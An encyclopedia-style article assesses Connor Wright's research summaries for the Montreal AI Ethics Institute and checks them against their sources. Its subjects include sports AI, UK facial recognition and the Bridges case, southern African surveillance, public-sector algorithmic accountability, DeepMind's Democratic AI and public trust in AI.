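# Connor Wright's research summaries for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

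## How the summaries came about and how they are built

Connor Wright is a writer and editor at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), an international non-profit that works to spread understanding of the ethics of artificial intelligence. Since July 2020, Wright has written research summaries for the institute's website. Each is a short article that restates one source (an academic paper, a report or a talk) for general readers, and most end with a few sentences of opinion. Their subjects range from facial recognition to Ubuntu, the southern African philosophy that a person becomes a person through relations with other people.

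Abhishek Gupta, a machine learning engineer who died in 2024, and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) in 2018 on the premise that citizens and policymakers can only shape AI if they know enough about it. According to MAIEI's *About* page, donations and sponsored content fund the institute, so it does not need to maximize clicks and can publish "unsexy content like summaries of research papers". It puts nothing behind a paywall. Gupta gave a more practical reason for the summaries in MAIEI's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020): so much new work came out every week that hardly anyone could keep up. That volume was the second State of AI Ethics Report, a periodic collection whose early volumes reprinted many of the website's summaries. In its foreword, Danit Gal, then a technology adviser at the United Nations, praised the series for making the field easier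 to enter but complained that, like most AI ethics work, it focused mainly on the West.

Wright began writing the summaries as an undergraduate. *From Rationality to Relationality* (Wright, 2020), posted on 18 July 2020, summarises a paper on Ubuntu by Sabelo Mhlambi, and Wright signed it as a third-year philosophy student at the University of Exeter. The October volume, which reprinted it, lists Wright as a researcher. The third volume, *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2021), lists Wright as Partnerships Manager, though the byline of a summary posted on 18 January still has "our researcher". An undated staff list from the institute describes Wright as both Partnerships Manager and an Exeter philosophy student, so Wright evidently took the job before finishing the degree.

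The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* series stopped for almost four years after Volume 6 (February 2022). When it resumed with Volume 7 in November 2025, Wright was Director of Partnerships and one of the report's editors. Butalid and Wright are the two named editors of Volume 8, subtitled *Power, Fracture, Resistance*, which appeared in November 2026.

### The two layouts

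A summary from 2020 opens with the byline and a note that the source's author and link are at the bottom of the page. The mini-summary, an abstract of a few sentences, comes next. The full summary follows as continuous text.

This layout has no separate place for the summariser's own view, so Wright could only put an opinion into the running text, next to the restatement, where the wording alone shows whose view it is. MAIEI warned in a note under the contents list of the October 2020 volume that the pieces combined summary with "insights from the research staff". The next four volumes repeated the note with small changes.

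The later layout has six parts. The byline ("Research summary by Connor Wright, our Partnerships Manager") and the source credit now appear together at the top. An Overview paragraph replaces the old mini-summary. It is followed by an Introduction, a Key Insights section that restates the source's main points, and a Between the lines section where the summary's writer gives an opinion.

MAIEI made the change in steps during the first half of 2021. By 18 January, "Overview" had replaced "Mini-summary", but the link was still at the bottom and the text had no headings. By 6 July, MAIEI was posting summaries with the new byline and the source credit above the text. The change moved opinion from the running text to a labelled section at the end, which readers interested only in the source can skip. Summarisers still express a view outside that section when they choose what to restate and what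 to drop.

### An example: AI in the sports industry

The piece of 18 January 2021 dates from the middle of this change and shows why a labelled section was useful. Wright (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarised PwC's *Artificial Intelligence Application to the Sports Industry* (2019), a 19-page paper by Andrew Barlow and Sathesh Sriskandarajah of the consulting firm's Australian branch. Writing for people who run sports organisations, they go through existing uses of AI, look for lessons in chess, Go and Formula One, raise some ethical questions and end with a survey of the AI market.

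Wright's text is about 1,370 words long, with an overview of about 75 words followed by twelve paragraphs without headings. The first paragraph outlines the rest. The next four cover data for coaches, benefits for spectators, the highlight reels that IBM's Watson system helped make at Wimbledon in 2018, and chatbots and automated match reports. The five after that cover the victories of DeepMind's programs at chess and Go, refereeing technology, Formula One, AI as an assistant coach, and human creativity. The last two discuss ways forward and conclude the piece. Wright leaves out the market survey, as one would expect on an ethics site.

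Most of the examples come through in recognisable form, but several details changed on the way:

- Barlow and Sriskandarajah report a University of Sheffield study of Formula One results from 1950 to 2014, which found that the driver's share of performance had fallen from about 30% in the early 1980s to about 10%. Wright keeps the two figures but credits the study to Mike Hanlon, who wrote an article on the best drivers that PwC also cites. Wright leaves out the study's average for 1979 to 2014, which was 14% for the driver and 86% for the car and team.
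- Wright presents the driver's small part as something that new technology is bringing about. In the source it is old news: a team principal of the 1970s already compared drivers to interchangeable light bulbs.
- Virtual reality headsets that put a fan in a stadium seat have no counterpart in the source, which mentions only augmented reality, as a feature of Wimbledon's chatbot.
- Wright puts the words "unlock human creativity" in quotation marks and gives them to Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo. The source has "release". Its reference for the remark is an article about the chess champion Garry Kasparov, so the attribution to Lee may already have been wrong there, and Wright passed it on.

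Wright makes a more serious mistake with the advice. Barlow and Sriskandarajah list areas that boards should consider before they introduce AI: a technology cap, privacy and data leakage, cyber security, resilience, "third party dependencies" and risk management. Wright turns "third party dependencies" into a proposal for third-party verification of the technology. The phrase refers to the risk of depending on outside suppliers, so the summary credits PwC with a safeguard that it did not propose. Wright keeps the technology cap and explains it as a way to preserve the human side of a sport, but leaves out privacy and cyber security, an odd omission for this readership. Barlow and Sriskandarajah also warn about in-game betting if data on athletes and games is exposed, but the summary mentions betting only among the benefits, as a decision that better data can inform.

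Wright promises in the first paragraph to close "with my own remarks", which can only mean the last paragraph, of about 80 words. Even that paragraph starts by restating what PwC's report shows. Wright then adds a mild opinion, that the innovations will keep coming and that any response to them should aim at fair competition and at keeping humans in sport.

Two paragraphs earlier, Wright gives the firmest opinion in the piece without marking it as opinion, stating that technological innovations "should be seen as gateways towards the evolution of sports". Barlow and Sriskandarajah had asked, without answering, whether play would become sterile once machines had worked out the most efficient way to do everything, or whether new and exciting play would arise to counter it. Wright also makes a more interesting point that goes beyond the source, which is that a tracker may malfunction and produce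 false data, and that coaches now find such data hard to question. PwC imagined coaches who pass on the machine's decisions, but did not discuss faulty trackers. In the later layout, both passages would have belonged in "Between the lines".

In April 2021 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reprinted the piece in *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4*, in a chapter on humans and technology. The edits were light and mostly stylistic, such as changing "very interesting takes" to "interesting takes", but two cuts changed the meaning. In January Wright had written that AI tools were "almost becoming assistant coaches" and were "being seen as" giving coaches the raw truth. The reprint drops both qualifications, so the tools are becoming assistant coaches and do give the raw truth. It keeps Hanlon, the third-party verification and the altered quotation. A summary's inclusion in a State of AI Ethics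 Report therefore does not show that anyone had checked it against its source.

### How many summaries, and on what

The site has no complete list of Wright's work because MAIEI files its posts under a shared account called "MAIEI". Volumes 3 and 4 of the State of AI Ethics Report name the writer of each summary in the contents list, but Volumes 2, 5 (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2021) and 6 (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2022) do not. The surname alone does not identify Connor Wright's work, because Grace Wright also wrote a summary of a paper on AI governance, which the institute posted in October 2022.

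Wright is credited with thirteen pieces, twelve research summaries and one event summary, across the bylines in Volumes 3 and 4, individual posts, and the site's listings for parts of 2021 and 2022. The real number is certainly higher. Volume 6 alone reprints more than forty summaries without naming their writers in the contents list.

| Theme | July 2020 to Volume 3 (January 2021) | Rest of 2021 | 2022 |
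|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical theory | Ubuntu and AI governance | Ubuntu and philosophical ethics | Ethics and the imitation game |
| Government and power | AI in the US government | Governance by algorithms | Resistance to algorithmic harms; Democratic AI |
| Privacy | Facial recognition | Big data and the privacy paradox | – |
| Education | Teaching AI ethics through science fiction | – | Teaching citizens to use AI responsibly |
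| Uses of AI | – | Sport; conversational AI (event) | – |
| Pieces | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The even spread over the years means little, because there are only thirteen summaries and the spread depends on which listings show a byline. The choice of subjects is more informative, since more than half of the summaries concern philosophy or questions of power and none covers a technical paper on machine learning. Other people summarised the technical papers, including Erick Galinkin, who covered those in Volumes 3 and 4 on how neural networks memorise and leak their training data. Wright also introduced other people's work in the opening remarks to the privacy chapter of Volume 3 and the introduction to a chapter on the AI ecosystem in Volume 6.

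A few items depart from the usual pattern of one paper and one summary. The event summary, from July 2021, gives ten points from a conversation between MAIEI and the software company Salesforce about chatbots and voice assistants. In November of that year, Wright (2021) summarised a talk by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz in *Ubuntu's Implications for Philosophical Ethics*, so the credit line reads "Original talk" where other summaries have "Original paper". MAIEI's first summary in Spanish appeared on 26 May 2022. Its subject is why citizens need to learn to use AI responsibly, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research Summaries* listing credits its source to Juan Carlos Muñoz and Idoia Salazar. MAIEI had been moving towards other languages for some months. Volume 6 of the State of AI Ethics Report, for which Salazar wrote the introduction on privacy, was the first to include a text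 in Spanish.

A Montreal AI Ethics Institute listing dates two more of Wright's summaries to the first week of June 2022. One summarizes a paper on resistance and refusal as responses to algorithmic harm, and the other a paper arguing that ethics is more than imitation. The summaries become less frequent after that year. The latest dated one in the count, on Democratic AI, is from 15 October 2022. In November 2023, Wright wrote a column about an event at the UK AI Safety Summit.

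By then researchers were increasingly summarising their own papers. Thilo Hagendorff had done so in June 2022 with a paper on how AI systems reproduce bias against animals. None of the five latest entries in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research Summaries* listing, from February to May 2025, is by Wright, and most are by people who had worked on the source. For example, Tess Buckley of techUK, a British trade association, summarised a techUK report on the responsible AI profession. People who summarise their own work are less likely to make mistakes like those in the sports piece, and they have less reason to use Between the lines to disagree with the source.

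## Facial recognition in Britain and surveillance in southern Africa

Wright wrote about facial recognition surveillance in the UK in September 2020, using the institute's older layout, and about surveillance in five African countries in March 2022, using the later one.

### What facial recognition does

Wright's *Research summary* (2020) covers the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Snapshot Paper* (2020), an overview of facial recognition in the UK. The Centre was an expert committee that the UK government set up to advise it on data and AI. It published the paper on 28 May 2020. Wright's summary, published on 13 September, links to an updated version that, by Wright's account, reported a court decision from August.

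Facial recognition software turns a face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features, and estimates how similar two templates are. Facial verification compares one face with one stored template, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or an airport gate checks a traveller against a passport. Facial identification compares a face with every template in a database to find out whose it is. Identification can be live, with cameras scanning people as they walk past, or retrospective, as when police compare a still from CCTV with their custody photographs. A phone unlocks automatically after a match, but a police officer or security guard usually decides what to do about a match from an identification system.

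Wright explains this accurately and adds, as the Centre does, that the controversy is mostly about live identification. The summary leaves out the setting that determines how often a system goes wrong. The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and whoever runs it chooses the score at which two faces count as a match. Lowering this threshold means the system flags more innocent people, while raising it means the system misses more wanted people. According to the Centre, a low threshold may be good enough for suggesting names in Facebook photos, while a bank would want a high one even if it sometimes locked out a real customer.

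### Accuracy and bias

The summary's most useful point is that "accuracy does not guarantee the elimination of bias". Suppose a system checks 1,000 faces, 900 from one group and 100 from another. If it makes mistakes on 1% of the first group and 10% of the second, it makes 19 errors, 9 in the first group and 10 in the second, and is 98.1% accurate overall. Yet people in the smaller group are ten times as likely to suffer an error, and they bear more than half of all errors although they make up a tenth of the faces. Removing every error in the larger group would raise overall accuracy to 99% without helping the smaller group.

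Wright attributes bias to the training data and says that even a set of more than 10 million images will produce a biased system if the faces in it are too alike. The Centre is more cautious, writing that unrepresentative data "could partly" explain the differences and that bias is not inevitable. It also says that most systems often perform worse for Black and Asian people and for women. Wright does not say who is affected, which is a serious gap in a passage about bias. Wright also does not mention that wrongful stops can affect some groups more than others even when the algorithm treats everyone alike, because the stops also depend on who is on the watchlist and who walks past the camera.

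Wright then says that private data collection can only make bias worse, since companies will tailor it to their own interests. But the Centre's main example in the May version is of data collected to reduce bias. A Google contractor paid Black people $5 for images of their faces to make Google's system more accurate for them, without telling them what the images were for. The Centre objected to the lack of informed consent. It also listed bias among the problems where industry's incentives may well match the public interest. Wright may still be right about companies in general, but the claim is Wright's own, and Wright doesn't identify it as such.

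The Centre also gave results from police trials, which Wright leaves out:

| Trials | Matches | Rejected by operator | Not stopped or lost in crowd | Wrongly stopped | Correctly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2018–2019 | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| South Wales Police, 2019 | 96 | 56 | 13 | 4 | 23 |

In London, 14 of the 22 people officers stopped were the wrong people. The Metropolitan Police had set up its system to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by, but cameras scan so many people who are not on a watchlist that even a tiny error rate can produce more false matches than true ones. Readers would have learned more about accuracy from these figures than from the size of a training set.

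### The Bridges case

Wright opens the summary's highlights with the civil liberties group Liberty's court case against South Wales Police over facial recognition. In Wright's account, the Supreme Court at first ruled the force's use of the technology lawful, but Liberty won on appeal because the force had breached the Human Rights Act, the "Data Privacy Act" and the Equality Act.

Wright gives the right outcome but names the wrong court and one wrong Act. The Divisional Court, part of the High Court, dismissed the claim in September 2019. The Court of Appeal cannot overrule the Supreme Court, the UK's highest court, so events could not have happened as Wright describes. The correct Act is the Data Protection Act 2018. The Centre's May version names both correctly. The claimant was Edward Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff whom Liberty supported, although the Centre had also written that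 Liberty took the force to court.

The Court of Appeal set out the facts in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Between May 2017 and April 2019, the force used live facial recognition about 50 times at public events and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The software compared each face with a watchlist and immediately deleted the biometric data of anyone who did not match. If it found a possible match, an officer looked at both images before anyone intervened. Bridges said that the cameras had captured his face twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. One of the watchlists for the shopping street contained 536 people, in effect everyone in the area whom the force suspected of a crime.

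The appeal succeeded on three of its five grounds in August 2020, as the court's press summary, the Court of Appeal's *The Queen (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), explains:

- Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and any interference with it must be "in accordance with the law". The existing rules gave no clear guidance on who could go on a watchlist or where police could use the cameras, which left officers too much discretion.
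- The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, because its writers had assumed that the cameras did not infringe Article 8.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The Equality Act requires public authorities to consider such effects.

The third successful ground involved the same problem as the invented example. A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 false, and had seen no sign of bias. The alerts were false 66% of the time for men and 82% of the time for women. The judges replied that these figures covered only people who had set off an alert. To measure bias, the force also needed to know how many people of each group had passed the cameras, like the 900 and the 100 in the example, but the software had deleted that information to protect their privacy. The force could not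 examine the training data either, because the manufacturer treated the details as commercially sensitive. The judges noted no clear evidence that this software was biased, but concluded that the force had broken its duty by never checking.

Wright concludes from the case that "civilians can feel empowered to call out governments and big corporations" over technology that seems untouchable, and that society is not obliged to accept it. The decision gives only limited support for this, partly because no company was a defendant. The judges also rejected two of Bridges's grounds, holding on one of them that the force's use of facial recognition was proportionate because its potential benefits were great and its impact on him was minor. They did not tell the police to stop using it, and clearer policies could fix the problems they had identified. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), a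 commentary by a barristers' chambers, called the result "a narrow victory".

A later case confirmed how narrow the *Bridges* ruling was. In February 2024, live facial recognition in London led police to mistake Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, for his brother. When Thompson declined to give fingerprints, officers threatened him with arrest. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024. The High Court dismissed their claim in *The King (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The policy allowed live facial recognition in only three defined situations and set criteria for watchlists and locations, so the faults found in *Bridges* did not arise. The claimants had not argued that the technology was unlawful in principle. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge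 to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal would follow. On this record, a citizen backed by a well-organised group can force the police to adopt better rules, which is a real achievement, but has not been able to make them stop using facial recognition.

Wright also lists several UK laws as "reassurances", including those South Wales Police had broken. This seems to miss what the appeal meant for the law itself, since the judges had found that legislation, the national camera code and the force's own policies together left officers too much discretion. Wright credits the legal protection to the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, but police use comes under a separate part of the Data Protection Act, which implements a different EU law.

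Wright covers bias but none of the other risks that the Centre discussed. The summary does not explain the worry that cameras at demonstrations could discourage protest, or the threat to privacy, even though *Bridges* was mainly a privacy case. It also omits both the use of the technology by shops and property developers and the calls for a ban or a temporary halt.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, describes the current rules as a "patchwork" and promises a specific law, an independent watchdog and a statutory code for police. The government had not yet introduced the bill in Parliament when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner published *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) on 17 November.

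### Five reports from southern Africa

Wright (2022), in *Reports on Communication Surveillance in Botswana, Malawi and the DRC*, summarised a webinar at which researchers presented five reports. The full title also mentions Chinese digital infrastructure in Zambia, but not Angola, the subject of the fifth report. The Media Policy and Democracy Project, jointly run by two South African universities, organised the webinar. It had also commissioned the Botswana report, according to *Academic calls for law on communications interception*, an article in the Botswana newspaper Mmegi.

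Wright's account gives these findings:

- Botswana has no general law on the surveillance of digital communications. The authorities rely on one provision in the Counter-Terrorism Act and another in the Intelligence and Security Service Act. Tachilisa Balule, a law professor, considers that both fall far short of the constitution and of international human rights law.
- Malawi passed legislation in 2016–2017 on collecting and centralising public data. In 2017 it introduced a national identity card, which people need in order to open a bank account or register a SIM card.
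- The government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) monitors people online and blocks websites. Trésor Maheshe Musole and colleagues describe digital surveillance there as a "repressive and destructive" use of power.
- Zambia adopted a smart city programme in 2015, with a national data centre first, then a broadband network and finally cloud platforms. It had no policy on cloud data and did not consult the public. Sarah Chiumbu notes that residents saw cameras go up without knowing what they were for.
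- Angola is, in the words of Rui Verde Santos, a "fertile field for experiments". Verde Santos set out to confirm that Israel was involved in surveillance there.

The detail is very uneven. Wright does not say whether Verde Santos confirmed the Israeli involvement. The facts about Malawi illustrate a general definition of surveillance technology, but Jimmy Kainja's report on the country gets only one sentence, which says that it "mapped the concerns". China appears in the title and in the one-line description of the Zambian report, but Wright says almost nothing about Chinese infrastructure and does not name a Chinese company, loan or product.

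Wright also generalises from five countries to all of Africa, describing the continent in the overview as lacking rigorous data laws and education on digital rights. Under the heading "Africa is not a blank canvas", Wright still presents Africa as a place where foreign firms can experiment because few laws stop them.

In "Between the lines", Wright takes up Balule's view that the "major obstacle" is people's ignorance of their own rights. He calls Verde Santos's suggestion of short, plainly written blog posts "a wise first step" and trusts that citizens, given the opportunity, will examine these projects properly. He is less sure that governments and companies want to take part.

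Botswana's recent history suggests that ignorance is only part of the problem. Wright suggests that the push for education has lacked a spark because controversies have been rarer than they might have been. But Ndlovu, writing in the first issue of *Southern Africa Digital Rights*, describes revelations in 2020 and 2021 that implicated Botswana's government as a client of notorious spyware makers. In early 2022, media and human rights groups in Botswana received support from across the region over a surveillance bill, which Wright does not mention. By May the bill had become law, and the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Botswana journalists remain vigilant under new surveillance law* (2022) found that older laws requiring court orders had not stopped police from extracting private content from journalists' devices. Blog posts can do little to prevent this, and a new statute may not help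 either if the police ignore it.

### Why governments buy the technology

Wright leaves open what governments want. Bulelani Jili took up that question in 2023 in *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?*, published by DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Jili argued that researchers had paid too much attention to China's motives and too little to those of its customers. His main case is Kenya, with examples from South Africa and Uganda. Governments there sought out surveillance systems to fight crime, strengthen national security and make up for missing digital infrastructure. In 2012, for example, Kenya awarded a Chinese company a tender for cameras in central Nairobi.

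Supply still matters in this account. Soft loans from the Export-Import Bank of China made the systems affordable, and Chinese companies typically sell cameras together with data centres and other equipment. Jili cites an estimate that China supplies about 70% of Africa's digital infrastructure, so a government that wants a network may have few alternatives. The evidence for local demand is mixed in quality. Jili spent eleven months on fieldwork in Nairobi and interviewed a former official, but supports one broad statement about African demand with a case study by Huawei. The Chinese company sells many of these systems and has an obvious interest in presenting its sales as a response to demand.

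In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili (2025) reports that sixteen African governments routinely use Huawei surveillance technology. Whether a country is democratic or authoritarian is a poor predictor of whether it will buy such systems, which counts against the idea that China is simply exporting authoritarian rule. Jili warns against treating Africa as a stage for foreign powers, but also against romanticising African choices by ignoring the conditions in which governments make them. Leaders who buy surveillance to strengthen the state may weaken it by handing functions such as policing to a foreign company. When the systems fail to reduce crime, officials tend to see the failure as a reason to invest in more technology.

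Jili's main cases do not include any of Wright's five countries, so the findings may not carry over in full. Like the webinar, Jili finds that governments install these systems before they have adequate rules and without public consent. The findings also expose a weakness in Wright's remedy. If governments buy surveillance because they want it, the doubt Wright raises only in the last sentence is the main difficulty. Better-informed citizens would still need courts, elections or organised campaigns to change what their governments buy.

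In both summaries, Wright describes a technology that arrived before adequate rules and puts most hope in ordinary people, who can go to court in Britain and learn about their rights in southern Africa. The British piece is more confident. Wright's view of what the case proves comes early in the full summary, right after the account of the judgment, and a hurried reader could mistake it for the Centre's. The African piece ends with a doubt, in a labelled section of four sentences, two of which mostly repeat the panellists' recommendations. Wright's strongest demand, that "substantial legal reform is desperately needed", appears outside that section, in Key Insights, and is not attributed to any panellist.

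## Accountability, fairness and explainability in automated decisions

Members of the public play a larger part in three other summaries from 2021 and 2022, which cover citizens who help write the rules for government algorithms, players who vote on how to share money, and museum visitors who say which uses of AI they trust.

### Holding public bodies to account

Governments use algorithms to decide on welfare claims, look for fraud and set priorities in social care. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, is an international study of the policies meant to keep such systems in check. Wright (2021) summarised it under the same title. The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research body, AI Now was then at New York University, and the Open Government Partnership brought together 78 countries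 and 76 local governments.

The three organisations collected more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, and interviewed officials and campaigners in six countries and two cities. They define accountability to mean that those who build, buy or use an algorithm must be able to justify it and can face consequences for its effects. Wright omits this definition, which would have helped readers see why a voluntary charter is weaker than a law.

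The executive summary of the report sorts the policies into eight types. Wright lists six and gives a "Problem" for each.

| Type in the report | An example from the report | Weakness according to Wright |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and guidelines | UK Data Ethics Framework | They oblige nobody to do anything specific |
| Prohibitions and moratoria | Morocco's pause on facial recognition | They assume that nobody should ever use the technology, and that regulation will be adequate in a couple of years |
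| Public transparency | Registers of algorithms in Amsterdam and Helsinki | Not listed |
| Impact assessments | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | They offer the public no clear way to take part |
| Audits and inspections | Reviews by the Swedish and Dutch state auditors | They need adequate data from the company, and a system that performs the same afterwards |
| Independent oversight bodies | West Midlands Police's ethics committee | Their influence may be tiny |
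| Rights to hearing and appeal (Wright: "human intervention") | The GDPR | They assume that a human makes the process fairer, though algorithms influence humans too |
| Procurement conditions | Amsterdam's standard contract clauses | Not listed |

Most of these criticisms are fair, but some are stated too briefly. A permanent ban rests on the assumption that a technology should never be used, while a moratorium rests on the assumption that adequate rules will eventually exist. Wright joins the two assumptions with "and", which implies that every ban needs both. A moratorium also doesn't need a fixed length. Morocco's, for example, was due to end once safeguards existed.

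In an impact assessment, an agency works out what harm a system could do, usually before using it. Wright correctly says that the public has little part in this. The people affected were originally meant to help define the harms, but the three organisations say that most agencies use the assessments for internal checks and often do not publish them. Wright does not mention this secrecy, although it makes the problem worse.

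According to the executive summary, audits are still occasional and not a standard part of policy on government algorithms, which is a more basic problem than the one Wright raises. Wright's doubt about oversight bodies applies more to the West Midlands committee, which can only advise, than to places in the United States where legislators oversee police surveillance.

The most important change concerns appeals. Under the policies the three organisations describe, people learn of a decision, present evidence and can appeal to a neutral body. Wright turns this into "appeals to human intervention", which bring a human into the process to make it fairer. But a right of appeal belongs to the person affected, whereas a human reviewer may be an official who works with the algorithm every day. Wright's point that algorithms influence human judgement is a good objection to such reviewers, but a much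 weaker one to an independent hearing. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, also argued against relying on human overseers, and proposed institutional oversight with democratic public review.

The two missing types are procurement conditions and public transparency. Procurement conditions let a government buy only systems that meet its standards and hold the supplier liable if they do not. They address the dependence on outside suppliers that Wright misread in the sports paper. Public transparency includes registers, published source code and explanations of how a system reaches its decisions, which French law requires. Leaving it out weakens Wright's own case for participation, because people cannot object to a system they do not know about.

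Wright mentions one transparency rule, Canada's requirement to publish government-owned source code, and compares it with New Zealand's Algorithm Charter to show that the same policy can work very differently in two contexts. But by Wright's account, the charter asks agencies to publish how they collected and stored their data. That is a different policy, so the comparison cannot show how one policy works in two places.

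### Must policy first learn from the public?

In "Between the lines", Wright is sure that policy "must first learn from the public". The three organisations largely agree, and their fifth of six findings is that governments should make participation a core goal. Their first finding, which Wright mentions only briefly, is that accountability works better with binding law and clear incentives inside government.

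Their evidence shows that governments seldom learn from the public. Most of the policies had no clear, formal way for people to take part, and consultations mostly reached selected groups, including the officials who had to carry out the policy. New Zealand, Oakland and Seattle were among the exceptions.

The report does not show that participation leads to better policies, so it does not justify Wright's "for sure". Most of the policies were only two or three years old, and the three organisations did not set out to measure how well each one worked. They interviewed decision-makers and members of civil society, not a cross-section of the people whom algorithms affect. They also argue for participation cautiously, crediting the argument to "proponents" in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Algorithmic accountability needs meaningful public participation*. Wright's recommendation is still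 reasonable, and one can defend it without such evidence on the ground that people deserve a say in decisions about their own lives.

Wright also argues from the value of human intervention in decisions to the value of "public intervention" in policy. This is an odd step, because an official who checks one welfare decision does a very different job from a citizen who helps write the rules for all of them.

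Wright hopes that press coverage can make policies "societally binding", beyond their force in law. Officials told the three organisations that worries about reputation had encouraged agencies to publish more. But the study left out investigative journalism as a way of holding governments to account, and treated press coverage as a support for binding law. Campaigners in New Zealand evidently do not think publicity is enough, since they want to turn the voluntary charter into legislation. Wright also suggests that access to the media could remedy people's unequal means of taking part. The report's own suggestions, according to Computer Weekly, were educational material and ample time to respond.

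### An AI that learns what people vote for

Wright (2022) summarised *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a paper on an experiment in which people voted on rules for sharing money. The researchers, from the AI company DeepMind and several British universities, wanted to know whether an AI system could design a rule that most people preferred.

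Four players receive coins in each round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then determines how much each player gets back. One "head" player always receives 10 coins, while the three "tail" players all receive the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. The researchers first tried three traditional rules on 756 people:

- The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. If all four players have 10 coins and put in everything, each gets back 16. If one player keeps the 10 coins, that player ends the round with 22 and the others with 12. Contributions fell over time.
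- The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what that player put in. Contributions rose, but those who started with little stayed far behind.
- The liberal egalitarian rule pays according to the fraction of their coins that players put in. Suppose the head player has 10 coins, the others have 2 each, and everyone puts in everything. Each then gets back 6.4, so the head player loses 3.6 coins and the others gain 4.4. Tail players learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat.

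Wright explains these problems well but skips how the AI found its rule. The researchers trained neural networks on earlier games to imitate human players. Another AI system then tried ways of sharing the fund among these virtual players and learned to win their votes through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). The virtual players tended to vote for whichever rule had paid them more relative to their starting coins, because this best predicted how real people voted. Finally, real players played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted between them. The researchers could use the new data to improve the virtual players.

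The resulting rule, the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that players get almost nothing back unless they put in about half their coins. It therefore helps people who start with little and punishes those who contribute little. Wright says the rule was popular but never explains what it does.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
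| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule developed with purely self-interested virtual players | 421 of 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | about 152 of 244 | 62% |

Wright gives none of these figures, so readers can't tell a 55% win from a 66% one. He does report the main exception, which occurred when starting coins were most unequal. The AI's rule then got only 47% against the liberal egalitarian one, a result Koster and colleagues treated as no reliable difference.

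Wright calls the fourth rival "a new radical mechanism", which obscures its purpose. Koster and colleagues called it the "rational mechanism" and used it to test whether the AI needed any data from real people. When players started with unequal coins, it paid out mostly to the tail players. The head player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the tail players it was supposed to help. The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave less than the AI's rule did to tail players who had contributed generously.

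### Popular is not the same as fair

Winning these votes is some evidence that a rule is fair. The players had experienced both rules and had money at stake, and the AI's rule combined high output with relatively low inequality. But players mostly voted for the rule that had paid them more, which may not be the one they would have called just. Chance alone decided which player started with more coins, and people might judge redistribution differently if that player had earned them.

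A majority can also vote for a rule that treats the minority badly. Three of the four voters were tail players, so a rule could win by pleasing them at the head player's expense. The head player could limit this by refusing to contribute, but a minority with nothing to withhold would not have that protection. The voting procedure was also gentler on the minority than ordinary majority rule, because a rule with three of the four votes had a 75% chance of applying in the last rounds and the other rule still had a 25% chance.

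Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, and suggest that designers could build protection for minorities into the AI's goal. Wright passes on the warning, but also writes that the researchers avoided bias by not giving the AI their own values and setting "the goal of democracy" instead. Choosing to follow the majority is itself a value judgement, and Koster and colleagues present it as open to question.

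After a reminder that the researchers do not advocate government by AI, Wright comments that "the human will stay firmly in-the-loop for now". Wright and the researchers have different reasons for keeping humans involved. Koster and colleagues see their method as a way to develop policies, and want elected representatives to decide whether to put them into practice. Wright warns against getting carried away, pointing to driverless cars, which were "still years away". Unlike the researchers' reason, Wright's would lose its force once the technology improved. Wright does not return to the objection from the year before, that a human in the process may not make it any fairer.

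*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later paper co-written by several members of the team, reviews the wider field of using machine learning to design auctions and tax policies.

### What museum visitors trusted

Wright (2021) asks whether the general public trusts AI more than computing students do. The summary shares its title with its source, *Risk and Trust Perceptions of the Public of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a conference paper by Crockett, Garratt and colleagues (2020). Their small study, conducted in late 2019, involved 54 visitors to a science museum in Manchester and 25 students at a nearby university. A researcher led a discussion of a news story about each use of AI, and participants then wrote down whether they would trust that use and rated its risk from 0 to 10. They also responded to ten general statements on a five-point scale.

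| Question | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI to filter malicious email | 74% | 90% |
| Would trust AI to diagnose from medical images | 65% | 57% |
| Would trust AI to detect fake videos | 63% | 52% |
| Would trust a driverless car that had passed a security test | 37% | 52% |
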